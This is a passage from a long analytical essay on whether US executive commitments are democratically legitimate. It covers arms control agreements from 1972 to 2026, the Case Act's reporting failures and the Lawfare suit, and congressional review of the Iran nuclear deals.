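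The statute applies only to actions that "obligate" the United States. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes "reciprocal unilateral measures," in which each government announces a step of its own and hopes the other will match it. Neither is obligated to the other, so the statute does not apply. George Bunn was the first general counsel of the agency the act created, which gives his reading some weight. Washington and Moscow had used such measures long before 1991. In the 1960s they announced cuts in their production of nuclear material and secretly withdrew some troops from East and West Germany.

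The act therefore restricts a president's promises to reduce arms, but not the reductions themselves. The distinction makes some sense. After a president scraps a missile, Congress can pay for a new one the next year, unless the president has promised not to have the missile, in which case paying for a new one would put the country in breach.

### The two agreements of 1972

The State Department (1972) told Nixon that limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons. A country that expects its rival to shoot down most of its missiles has a reason to build more of them. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The United States could finish the site it was building in North Dakota but had to abandon another in Montana.

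The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction. At sea, the ceilings were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Nixon accepted the smaller numbers because the United States had more long-range bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not restrict.

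Both agreements relied on "national technical means" of verification, chiefly satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide things from them, and a joint commission would discuss suspected violations.

The State Department recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate. It recommended sending the Interim Agreement to both houses because that agreement was a stopgap until the two countries could negotiate a fuller treaty. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2. The House approved the Interim Agreement 330 to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, and the Senate approved it in September.

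The votes changed later policy despite their wide margins. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers and rejected the argument that American technology made up for them. An article in the Congressional Record (1972) reports him saying of any permanent treaty that "technology cannot substitute for numbers." Congress attached his amendment asking that a future treaty not leave the United States with smaller intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The next agreement set equal ceilings. Christiano's point that a power to refuse gives a say over content holds here, though Congress influenced the next agreement rather than the one it was voting on.

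Congress also used the resolution, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), to endorse part of a nonbinding declaration of principles that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed in Moscow. It endorsed the passages about avoiding military confrontation, although no law required members to vote on the declaration.

Nixon acted before these votes. He and Brezhnev had agreed that neither country would do anything the two texts prohibited while approval was pending, and the defense secretary suspended work on the site in Montana. This "standstill" looked much like an obligation to limit arms that no treaty or statute had yet authorized. The Justice Department admitted that one could make a "technical argument" to that effect, but it found no violation. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to stop presidents from acting on their own, whereas Nixon was asking for approval and had spoken of "full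 partnership" with the legislature. It also relied on the principle that a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before ratification. The department's lawyers worked from a summary of the standstill and had not seen its text.

The lawyers' opinion is convincing for a pause of a few months that either side could end by giving notice. Their claim that Nixon could probably refuse to spend money on the affected projects, even if Congress had ordered him to, is more troubling. If they were right, Congress could not have used its control of money to keep a weapon the president had agreed to give up. Two years later Congress passed a law against presidents withholding funds in this way.

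### What a vote did for the ABM Treaty

During the ABM Treaty's thirty years, the Senate's consent mattered in some disputes but not in others. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted one and agreed to take the radar down. Without the treaty, satellites could still have photographed the radar, but American officials would have had no agreed rule to cite against it.

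In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted tests of space-based defenses if they used new technology. But in 1972 the State Department had told Nixon, in a letter sent to the Senate with the treaty, that the text prohibited developing or testing space-based systems. Senators protested that a president could not get their consent to one meaning and then adopt another. Koplow's *Constitutional Bait and Switch* includes the treaty among its cases of executive reinterpretation. Congress used its control of funding to hold the administration to the earlier reading, and in the 1990s it passed legislation requiring changes to the treaty to go through the treaty process, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* recounts.

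None of this gave Congress a say in ending the treaty. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests." George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without a vote, and a court dismissed a suit by House members who objected. So a later government could undo the most thoroughly authorized of the four commitments as easily as one no legislature had approved.

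### SALT II and the Senate that never voted

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before its replacement was ready. Each government announced that it intended to stay within the old limits while talks continued. Neither called this an obligation, so Jimmy Carter did not ask Congress to extend the agreement.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and it was to run through 1985. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The overall limit was to fall to 2,250, which would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250. The two sides would again rely mostly on satellites to check compliance, and counting rules would settle which missiles had multiple warheads.

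The Senate examined the treaty closely. On 25 September, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) held a closed hearing on how well the Soviet Union had kept the 1972 agreements, and at the end asked the administration to declassify the hearing record. Three weeks later, the committee had a version it could publish. This shows that a legislature can discuss intelligence and inform the public without revealing secrets.

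The Senate Foreign Relations Committee narrowly supported the SALT II treaty, but approval by two thirds of the full Senate looked doubtful. In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the majority leader to delay the vote, and the Senate never held it. Carter said he would observe the limits anyway if the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed" while running for president, but in office he did much the same as Carter, announcing in 1982 that he would not undercut it. To stay within the limits, the navy cut up old missile submarines as new ones went to sea. Reagan abandoned the limits in May 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and that November the air force exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

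It is hard to say that anyone authorized compliance with the unratified SALT II treaty. The Senate had not consented, and voters in 1980 had elected the candidate who opposed the treaty. The principle that protects a signed treaty until ratification could not cover six years in which ratification was no longer expected. The best legal account is that two presidents chose a level of armament that happened to match the treaty's limits.

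Ponsonby's idea that silence can count as approval is a better argument for legitimacy here than it was in Britain. The text was public, and Congress voted each year on money for the forces concerned. Members who thought the limits dangerous could have tried to fund the old submarines. In 1986 the House, which by then seems to have wanted the limits more than the president did, voted to deny money for weapons above them. It dropped the demand only as Reagan was leaving to meet Gorbachev in Iceland.

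### Two televised announcements in 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, but it left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. They worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and mines, which were small, scattered across the republics and not limited by any treaty. One American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* called the shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen."

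On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. Bunn and Rhinelander put the number of warheads to be dismantled at over 3,000. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert and canceled several missile programs. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but said he would go ahead regardless.

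Gorbachev answered eight days later. His measures included eliminating nuclear artillery shells and mines, taking naval tactical weapons ashore, and taking 503 intercontinental missiles off alert (Bidgood and Revill, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, 2026). Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a second round in January 1992. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

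Neither Bush nor Gorbachev submitted these commitments to a legislature. The process in Washington was closed even by executive-branch standards. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff thought that tactical weapons abroad were essential to reassure allies, but officials understood that they could not refuse. Bush telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the main allied leaders before he spoke. Several senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's advisers had to persuade them that it was.

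### Speed, reversibility and publicity

The case for acting without a vote was about as strong in 1991 as it ever gets. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed that July, had taken about a decade to negotiate. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech, so a treaty on tactical weapons would probably have lost one of its parties before the Senate could consider it. Bunn and Rhinelander credit Gorbachev's measures with bringing tactical weapons back to Russia from Eastern Europe and from republics that were about to become independent. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed."

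Moscow had its own reasons to collect the weapons and might have done so anyway, perhaps more slowly. But Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a way to justify the move to his generals. Both sides also stood to save money. A Soviet official estimated that the measures would save 11 billion roubles, and Bush was facing a large deficit.

Bush's pledges also left later governments free to reverse them, since there was no treaty to withdraw from. He stopped deploying tactical nuclear weapons at sea in "normal circumstances," and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that this implicitly reserved a right to put them back in a crisis.

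Unlike the partition treaties or the Treaty of London, his main commitments became public within minutes of his making them. Voters had a year to consider them before the next presidential election.

### No inspectors, no debate and no duty to continue

The pledges included no way to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos but not artillery shells in a bunker. By 1997, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, the United States was confident that the warheads had returned to Russia but did not know how many of them Russia had dismantled. A senior Pentagon official reported that Russia had made "far less progress" and probably had about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States.

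How much this matters depends on why Bush acted. If he wanted equal reductions, he got a poor bargain. If he would have made the American cuts anyway, as he said, then any Russian cuts were a gain, and inspectors would have been helpful but not essential. The second view fits the record better. Still, his willingness to cut alone reflected a judgment about American security, and Congress never voted on it.

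The lack of debate is harder to excuse than the lack of inspectors. Congress was in session when Bush spoke. He had reason to keep the plan secret until he had told Gorbachev and the allies, which he did on the day of the speech, but not after he had announced it. Dismantling thousands of warheads takes years, so members could still have voted in October on whether to support the plan. A vote would have made Cheney's concern about allies public, and supporters could have answered it. Bush might have replied that a debate that went badly could frighten Moscow out of responding, which was a real risk for a week or two.

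Congress got involved later, to good effect. That autumn it voted money to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Gorbachev had also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which prompted members of both parties to propose an American halt that became law in October 1992. When the Senate consented to START II, the next treaty on long-range weapons, it set a condition in case the Russian parliament rejected the treaty. The president could then make the cuts only after consulting the Senate and submitting a finding that they were in the national interest. This condition was much weaker than a veto, but it required the president to give reasons before acting.

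The condition had become relevant because Russia now had a legislature that could refuse to approve a treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that treaties were easy to approve in the Soviet Union because the executive had all the power. In 1997, when the Russian parliament had gone more than two years without approving START II, they suggested that the two presidents might use parallel announcements to keep arms control going until the treaty could be approved. They meant this as a temporary measure, but acting because a legislature has considered a question and will not approve is different from acting before it has had time to consider it.

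Finally, neither side had any duty to continue. Bidgood and Revill warn that the flexibility of unilateral steps can lead to sudden, destabilizing reversals. They recommend measures that require sacrifice and are "difficult to reverse," since a rival will otherwise suspect propaganda. The advice is sensible diplomacy, but it conflicts with the best democratic argument for such measures, that later voters can change course. A president who follows it will make a unilateral step more credible abroad by leaving the next president less choice.

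### Whether giving up weapons needs less consent

Reducing its own arsenal doesn't require a government to tax its citizens, send them to fight, or coerce anyone, whereas proposed limits on AI would restrain private companies. The president commands the armed forces and routinely decides where to put their weapons. If legitimacy is mainly about justifying coercion, as Rawls thought, a decision to store some warheads seems to need no more consent than any other military order.

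But weapons protect people, or at least many voters and legislators believe they do. If a president cuts an arsenal too far, the citizens who depend on it bear the risk, just as they bear the risk of a promise to defend an ally. Allies who rely on American weapons also bear the risk of cuts, and they have no vote in Congress. Canceling a weapon also overrides the members of Congress who voted to pay for it.

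Some members of Congress want control even over arms cuts the Senate has already approved. In 2013 the House debated an amendment to deny money for reductions under New START, a treaty the Senate had approved in 2010. The Council for Livable World's *Congress is overstepping its bounds* (2013) called such amendments "harmful and mindless interventions." The council campaigns for arms control. One can agree with it about the policy and still think the House was doing what Madison had defended in 1796.

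Whether a change increases or reduces arms seems less important than whether anyone can reverse it and how bad a mistake would be. A president can easily put bombers back on alert but cannot easily replace 3,000 dismantled warheads. Still, the United States kept thousands of long-range warheads in 1991, so it could have deterred an attack even if Russia had cheated on everything. A president who proposed to scrap most of those as well could not fairly call the decision merely administrative, even without a promise to a foreign government.

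One good approach is for the executive to cut weapons first and the legislature to vote later on making the cut permanent. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking Congress, and his decision helped produce the convention banning them, which the Senate approved in 1974. No such vote followed the 1991 cuts to tactical nuclear weapons, and no treaty limits those weapons even now.

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits, and a Russian analyst in Bidgood and Revill's study thought in March 2026 that Moscow still appeared to be observing them to some extent. In November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the American, Russian and Chinese leaders issued a statement in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear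 risks. The statement set no limits on weapons, so the 1961 act gave Congress no vote on it.

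## The Case Act and the agreements Congress did not see

Apart from arms limits, Congress had no general rule about executive commitments until 1972, when it passed the Case–Zablocki Act, usually called the Case Act. The act required the State Department to report these commitments to Congress but gave members no vote on them. The department has often reported late, and some agreements seem never to have reached Congress.

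### What senators found in 1969 and 1970

During the Vietnam War, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee set up a subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the air force, to find out what the United States had promised other governments. It found agreements on bases and military aid that Congress had never heard of. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration had secretly promised to help equip an Ethiopian army of 40,000 men in return for the continued use of a communications base. In 1965 American officers had worked out a plan with Thailand for fighting a communist attack together, much as British and French officers had made joint war plans before 1914.

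Senator Clifford Case and Representative Clement Zablocki wanted a law to keep Congress informed. As Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith explain in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), some senators had proposed a reporting rule in the 1950s as a milder alternative to a constitutional amendment restricting the treaty power. The Senate approved the reporting rule twice, but the House never acted.

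The 1972 act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. If the president thought publicity would harm national security, the text would go only to the two foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret. The country would already be bound by the time senators received the copies, but Case argued that the copies would let them judge whether an agreement should have come to them as a treaty.

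The act did not give the public a right to read the agreements. A separate law covered publication, and the State Department used that law's exceptions to exempt sixteen categories of agreement. Hathaway and colleagues cite a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that 807 binding agreements went unpublished between 2004 and 2014, some because they were classified.

### What Congress lost in *Chadha*

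For a time Congress had a stronger tool, the "legislative veto," which it wrote into many statutes that let the president make agreements. The executive had to send the finished agreement to Congress before it took effect. One house, or in some cases both, could then disapprove it, and the president could not overrule them.

In 1983 the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a man whom the House had voted to deport after the attorney general had decided to let him stay. The Court reasoned that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress then replaced the veto in some of the affected statutes with a requirement to pass a full law. In others it deleted the veto and left the president's power in place.

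*Chadha* made it much harder for Congress to stop an executive agreement. Before that 1983 decision, a simple majority of one house could sometimes do it. Afterwards Congress had to pass a bill, which a president who has just made the agreement will usually veto.

The ruling also weakened the claim that Congress had authorized the agreements that followed. Members who voted for these statutes had granted a power while keeping a check on it, and they might not have granted it without the check. But later members deserve some of the blame, because they could have tried to withdraw the power when they amended the statutes and mostly did not.

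### Five thousand memos

For decades nobody outside the government could tell how well the Case Act worked. The State Department sends Congress a short memo with each agreement, stating the legal authority for it among other things, but had rarely shown these memos to outsiders. Law professors Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689, covering agreements reported between January 1989 and January 2017. They compared the memos with the agreements the department had published and interviewed a dozen current and former government lawyers about how officials make and report agreements.

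Hathaway and colleagues concluded that the executive had probably not reported everything it should have. They also found that fewer than half of the memos cited a law that clearly and expressly allowed the executive to make a binding agreement, and that almost a fifth cited only authorities that, in the researchers' judgment, did not support one. The last two findings depend on how the researchers read the statutes, and government lawyers would surely read some more generously. But a memo that cites several laws without identifying the one that authorizes the agreement does not help a member of Congress check its legal basis.

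The study covered only unclassified agreements. Another legal scholar, Ashley Deeks, has estimated that the United States is party to between 1,000 and 1,800 secret ones.

Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith blamed decades of neglect, disorganization and scarce resources in both branches, and found no plot to deceive Congress. Drawing on his time in the State Department's treaty office, Hollis (2026) adds in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that officials build careers by concluding agreements, while reporting them is thankless paperwork. Congress twice tried to change this, in 1988–89 and 2005–07, by denying money to carry out agreements that it received late, but the delays continued.

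### The move to nonbinding instruments

The Case Act originally covered only binding agreements, so the executive could avoid it by making a promise nonbinding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, describes two databases containing more than three thousand American nonbinding agreements in total. One holds joint statements and communiqués, most of which were already public. The other holds formal memoranda and similar documents, many of them obtained through requests to more than twenty federal agencies. No office had kept a central record, so the collection depends on what the agencies could find and were willing to release.

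They concluded that most of the consequential international agreements of the three administrations before 2023 were nonbinding. Meanwhile, binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama. Officials had good reasons besides secrecy to prefer nonbinding agreements. These need no approval from Congress, and the executive maintains that it can make them on almost any subject, whereas most lawyers think that a sole executive agreement must relate to one of the president's own constitutional powers.

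Congress extended the Case Act to "qualifying nonbinding instruments" in December 2022, effective September 2023. The State Department must now send Congress each month the texts of these instruments and of binding agreements that the executive has recently concluded. It must report them again when they take effect, describe the legal authority for each, and post most of them on its website within 120 days after that.

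The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that a nonbinding instrument qualifies for reporting under the Case Act if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. These tests partly determine whether the AI commitments that Trump and Xi made in 2026 must be reported.

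The second test is valuable because it lets the minority party demand a text the majority would prefer not to see. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to ask for the terms on which El Salvador was imprisoning people deported from the United States, and the next month the State Department sent Congress the diplomatic notes. But she could ask only because Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the deal.

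Although the original law was a response to secret military commitments, the amendment exempts any nonbinding instrument made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Binding military agreements must still go to Congress, so a promise like the one to Ethiopia would have to be reported if it created a legal obligation. A contingency plan like the one with Thailand would probably be exempt as long as the two governments called it nonbinding.

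The exemption has a practical rationale, because military staffs sign large numbers of arrangements with their allies, many of them sensitive. Sensitivity justifies withholding a text from the public, which the act already allows for classified material, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the text from committees that have handled secret agreements since 1972.

It is also unclear whether the act covers unwritten nonbinding promises. The act requires officials to put binding oral agreements into writing but has no such rule for nonbinding ones.

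### What the auditors could count

The amendment requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, to check compliance every three years. GAO's *International Commitments* (June 2026) examined all 311 unclassified agreements and instruments that the State Department had reported under the new rules between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis notes that 88 were nonbinding.

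The department reported 90 of the 311 (29 percent) late, by an average of more than two months. One agreement concluded on 4 November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March. From a sample of 156, the auditors also estimated that the department had posted 86 percent of those the law required it to publish, but only 53 percent within the 120-day deadline. It posted nonbinding instruments on time about twice as often as binding agreements, so once the law covered nonbinding instruments, they were no harder for the public to see than binding ones.

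Joe Biden, who signed the amendment, was president for most of the audited period, so the delays did not begin with his successor. Missing a deadline by two months is also a fairly minor failing if the agreement will last for years.

More worrying, nobody knows which agreements are missing. GAO's auditors counted only those that agencies had given the State Department and did not look for others. The department does not ask agencies to confirm that they have submitted everything, and it called GAO's recommendation to do so unreasonable. Congress had also ordered the department to give its staff a way to report suspected violations, but it had not done so by May 2026.

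The department's explanations of legal authority were not much use either. Congress had asked for a detailed description of the authority behind each instrument, but for every nonbinding instrument in the period, the department sent the same paragraph, which relied on the president's constitutional power to represent the nation in foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service found that paragraph in all the department's statements through July 2026, including the one for a memorandum with Iran signed that June.

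### The Lawfare suit

On 6 March 2026, before the auditors reported, the online national security law publication Lawfare sued the State Department for failing to post agreements. Scott Anderson, Lawfare's general counsel, once worked in the State Department office that administers the Case Act. In *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026), he writes that the department posted some agreements in the first half of 2025 and then stopped in July, when it laid off many of its staff. When Lawfare sued, the department had not posted the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025.

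In *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, Lawfare asked for an order to post everything overdue (Wilczynski, 2026). Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, represents Lawfare. CREW (2026) says the missing texts include agreements on Costa Rica and Panama taking deportees, defense sales to Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and water deliveries from the Rio Grande.

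Chief Judge James Boasberg let most of the case go ahead on 31 August. In his opinion, which appears in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), he first considered whether Lawfare had suffered an injury that a court could remedy. The department argued that it had not, but Boasberg held that being denied information is itself an injury when a statute entitles the public to it. He also held that letting a clear deadline pass counts as a final decision that a court can review.

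The State Department suggested that other agencies might have failed to hand over the texts. Boasberg answered that Congress had placed the duty to publish on the department alone and given it "no escape hatch." The department also cited staff cuts, and he replied that every agency has limited resources.

Lawfare lost on two points. Boasberg dismissed its claim that the department had decided to stop obeying the act altogether, because the complaint contained too few facts to support it. He also dismissed its request for a special order compelling officials to act, since ordinary administrative law already provided a remedy.

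Boasberg held only that the claims about the named agreements were plausible, and at this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true. CREW overstates the ruling when it writes on its page that the court agreed that withholding the agreements "likely violates the law." Boasberg's ruling is still the latest, so no court has decided whether the department broke the law. The department seems to have caught up in part since Lawfare sued. By late September it had posted statements of legal authority for every month through July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it may not have posted every text.

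The decision matters beyond these agreements because courts have often refused to hear complaints about foreign policy, as they did when members of the House sued over withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A duty to publish gives citizens a right they may be able to enforce. However, Lawfare can win at most the text of a commitment already in effect.

### The democratic deficit and Hathaway's two tracks

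The democratic-deficit critique is that foreign policy escapes the authorization and scrutiny that democracies require of domestic law. Hathaway compares executive agreements with federal regulations, which the executive also writes under powers from Congress. An agency that regulates food labels, for example, must usually publish a draft, identify the law that authorizes it, and consider the public's comments. Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court. An executive agreement can bind the country just as firmly, but the public rarely learns of it beforehand, and courts don't routinely check whether the president had the power to make it.

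Her 2009 proposal has two tracks. Agreements that the executive now makes alone would go through a procedure like the one for regulations, and the others would require a vote.

Publishing a draft agreement for public comment shows the other side what the United States will accept. Congress had a similar concern in 1946, when it exempted foreign affairs from its general rules on public notice and comment. This concern is serious for a ceasefire or a prisoner exchange, but not for an agreement on vehicle standards, where manufacturers may spot mistakes that diplomats would miss.

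A bigger weakness is that the executive could avoid both tracks by making more of its promises nonbinding. Hathaway designed the proposal for binding agreements, so it would have to be extended to important nonbinding ones. In 2020 she, Bradley and Goldsmith proposed more modest reforms, mainly that the government publish almost every agreement and identify its main legal basis. Congress adopted part of this in 2022.

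### Delegation and routine business

One reply to Hathaway is that Congress gave away much of this power itself. Most executive agreements rest on statutes that passed both houses, and Congress can narrow those statutes or require its approval, as it did for arms limits in 1961. This is a good answer to the charge that presidents simply seized the power, but it is less convincing as proof that Congress consented to particular agreements, because so few of the memos cite a statute that clearly allows them.

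The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the Obama administration negotiated to strengthen copyright and trademark enforcement, shows how loosely officials can use the argument. They first said the president could conclude it on his own authority. After a senator and several scholars objected, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that Congress had called for international work on the subject and that the agreement was consistent with existing law. By that standard, a president could make a binding agreement on almost anything that Congress had already regulated. Congress's silence cannot count as consent either, since members cannot acquiesce in a practice they do not know about.

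Another reply is that most agreements are routine, and the published reports largely support this. They include agreements on satellite launches from Norway and on testing the skills of chemical laboratories, and voters are unlikely to object to missing a debate on either. But the same reports include the agreement that created Trump's Board of Peace, an international body first proposed for Gaza, and another that set up an investment fund with Ukraine. As legal authority for both, the State Department cited only the president's power to conduct foreign relations, which the Constitution does not mention in those words. With a complete list, members of Congress can quickly set aside the routine agreements, but they should not rely on the executive to decide which ones are routine.

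### Whether elections can check what nobody has read

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law no longer does much to restrain American presidents, contrary to the assumption behind the whole dispute. They say that Congress and the courts act too slowly and know too little, and that the statutes Congress passed in the 1970s to control the executive have mostly failed. In their view, politics restrains presidents better. A president needs public support to win elections and get things done, so he has to convince voters that he can be trusted. Some presidents even limit themselves to gain that trust, for instance by appointing members of the other party or making their decisions more openly.

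The history of the Case Act supports the first part of this argument. Congress has amended the act repeatedly and cut off money twice, but the State Department was still missing deadlines in 2025, so another amendment may not change much.

The second part is hard to defend for agreements that voters do not know about. Americans held three presidential elections between the promise to Ethiopia and its disclosure in 1970, but voters could not hold the promise against Eisenhower's party or the two Democratic presidents who kept it secret.

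Fear of leaks surely restrains presidents to some extent even when voters know nothing, as Posner and Vermeule could reply. The Hoare–Laval plan collapsed within days of appearing in the French press. But a leak depends on someone who knows the secret and is willing to take a risk, and a president who expects to leave office before that happens has little to fear. The Ethiopian promise stayed secret for about ten years before senators exposed it.

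Their theory works better when people know that a deal exists but have not seen its terms. Americans learned from the news in 2025 that the government was sending deportees to a prison in El Salvador. Without reading the diplomatic notes, they could judge the policy and the secrecy around it, but not what the United States had promised in return or for how long.

So political restraint depends on information that presidents have reason to withhold, which a disclosure law can provide. The law in turn probably needs political pressure to work, since officials have treated its deadlines as optional whenever nobody important was paying attention. Posner and Vermeule are right that the statute is weak, but that is a reason to enforce it better rather than rely on elections.

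### Reading a commitment and agreeing to it

Citizens cannot consent to a particular promise unless it is disclosed to them or to representatives acting for them, but disclosure alone does not amount to consent. A tenant who receives a copy of a lease that someone else signed in her name knows its terms but has not agreed to them.

Ponsonby argued in 1924 that silence could count as approval if members had time to object before a treaty became binding. The original Case Act failed this test because Congress received the text only after an agreement had taken effect. The 2022 amendment does better for binding agreements that officials sign months before they take effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could use the interval to oppose or restrict such an agreement, although since *Chadha* it would usually need enough votes to override a veto. The amendment gives Congress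 no such interval for a nonbinding instrument that takes effect on signature.

Shortly before it passed the Case Act, Congress considered but did not adopt proposals that would have given it more time by requiring the executive to submit agreements at least 60 days before they took effect.

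## The Iran nuclear deals of 2015 and 2026

In 1972 Congress declined to require advance review of executive agreements in general, but in 2015 it required such review for agreements about Iran's nuclear program. It acted because Barack Obama was about to make a major nonbinding commitment without asking for a vote. Members had two months to study the deal, and majorities in both houses opposed it, but it took effect anyway. Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. In June 2026, after a war with Iran, he signed his own memorandum, and the fighting resumed within weeks.

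### What the 2015 deal exchanged

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran said that its nuclear program was peaceful, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers want, and stockpile at most 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

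In return, the United States and the European Union would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The American concessions mostly concerned "secondary" sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. Iran had to act first. Tess Bridgeman, a former lawyer in Obama's White House, recalls in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) that Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium. It also poured concrete into the core of its only reactor that could make weapons-grade plutonium. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after international inspectors verified these steps.

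Iran's steps were much harder to reverse than America's. Iran could not easily restore the reactor, while the United States had mainly issued waivers that a president could stop renewing.

### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

Secretary of State John Kerry told senators in March 2015 that the administration was not negotiating a legally binding plan. When a member of the House asked him that July why the deal was not a treaty, he answered that it had become impossible to get treaties through the Senate. Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats, so Obama would have needed at least 21 Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority a treaty requires. He would probably also have lost a simple majority vote in both chambers, because Republicans controlled the House too.

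There were better reasons for a nonbinding deal. The United States could restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, without arguing over whether it was breaking a treaty. Obama also didn't need new legislation, since the sanctions laws already let presidents waive many of the penalties. These points support the deal's legality, but Kerry's answer is a problem for its legitimacy, because an executive who avoids a vote because he expects to lose it can't also claim that the legislature would have agreed.

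On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that a deal Congress had not approved would be a "mere executive agreement" that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" and future Congresses could change. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking the deal would violate international law.

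The senators had the better legal argument about a nonbinding deal, although the UN Security Council later complicated the legal question by endorsing the deal. They were trying to wreck the negotiations, and a country can hardly bargain if its legislators write separately to the other side. But they also gave Iran accurate information about the kind of deal it was getting.

### How the review act works

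Two months later Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version but signed this one. The act covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is legally binding. A president therefore can't avoid review by calling the document a plan or memorandum.

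The president must send Congress the agreement within five days of reaching it, along with any side agreements. The secretary of state must report on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and the president must certify that the agreement meets American goals for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the president may not relieve statutory sanctions.

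The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) describes three possible outcomes of congressional review. If Congress passes a resolution of approval, sanctions relief can start at once. If Congress does nothing, relief can start when the 30-day review period ends. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the president cannot provide relief from the statutory sanctions, but the resolution does not end the agreement itself.

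The president can veto a resolution of disapproval. The ban on sanctions relief continues for up to 12 days after Congress passes the resolution, and for another 10 days after a veto so that Congress can try to override it. Misztal (2026) calculated in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* that these periods could have delayed relief under the 2026 memorandum until 10 August.

The review act nearly reverses the treaty clause's voting rule. If every member votes, 34 senators can defeat a treaty, but under the act either 34 senators or 146 House members can save an agreement by sustaining the president's veto.

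### The votes of September 2015

Obama sent the deal to Congress on 19 July. The act gave Congress 60 days to review an agreement submitted that summer, so members had until 17 September. By 2 September, 34 senators had announced their support, enough to sustain a veto if Congress voted to reject the deal.

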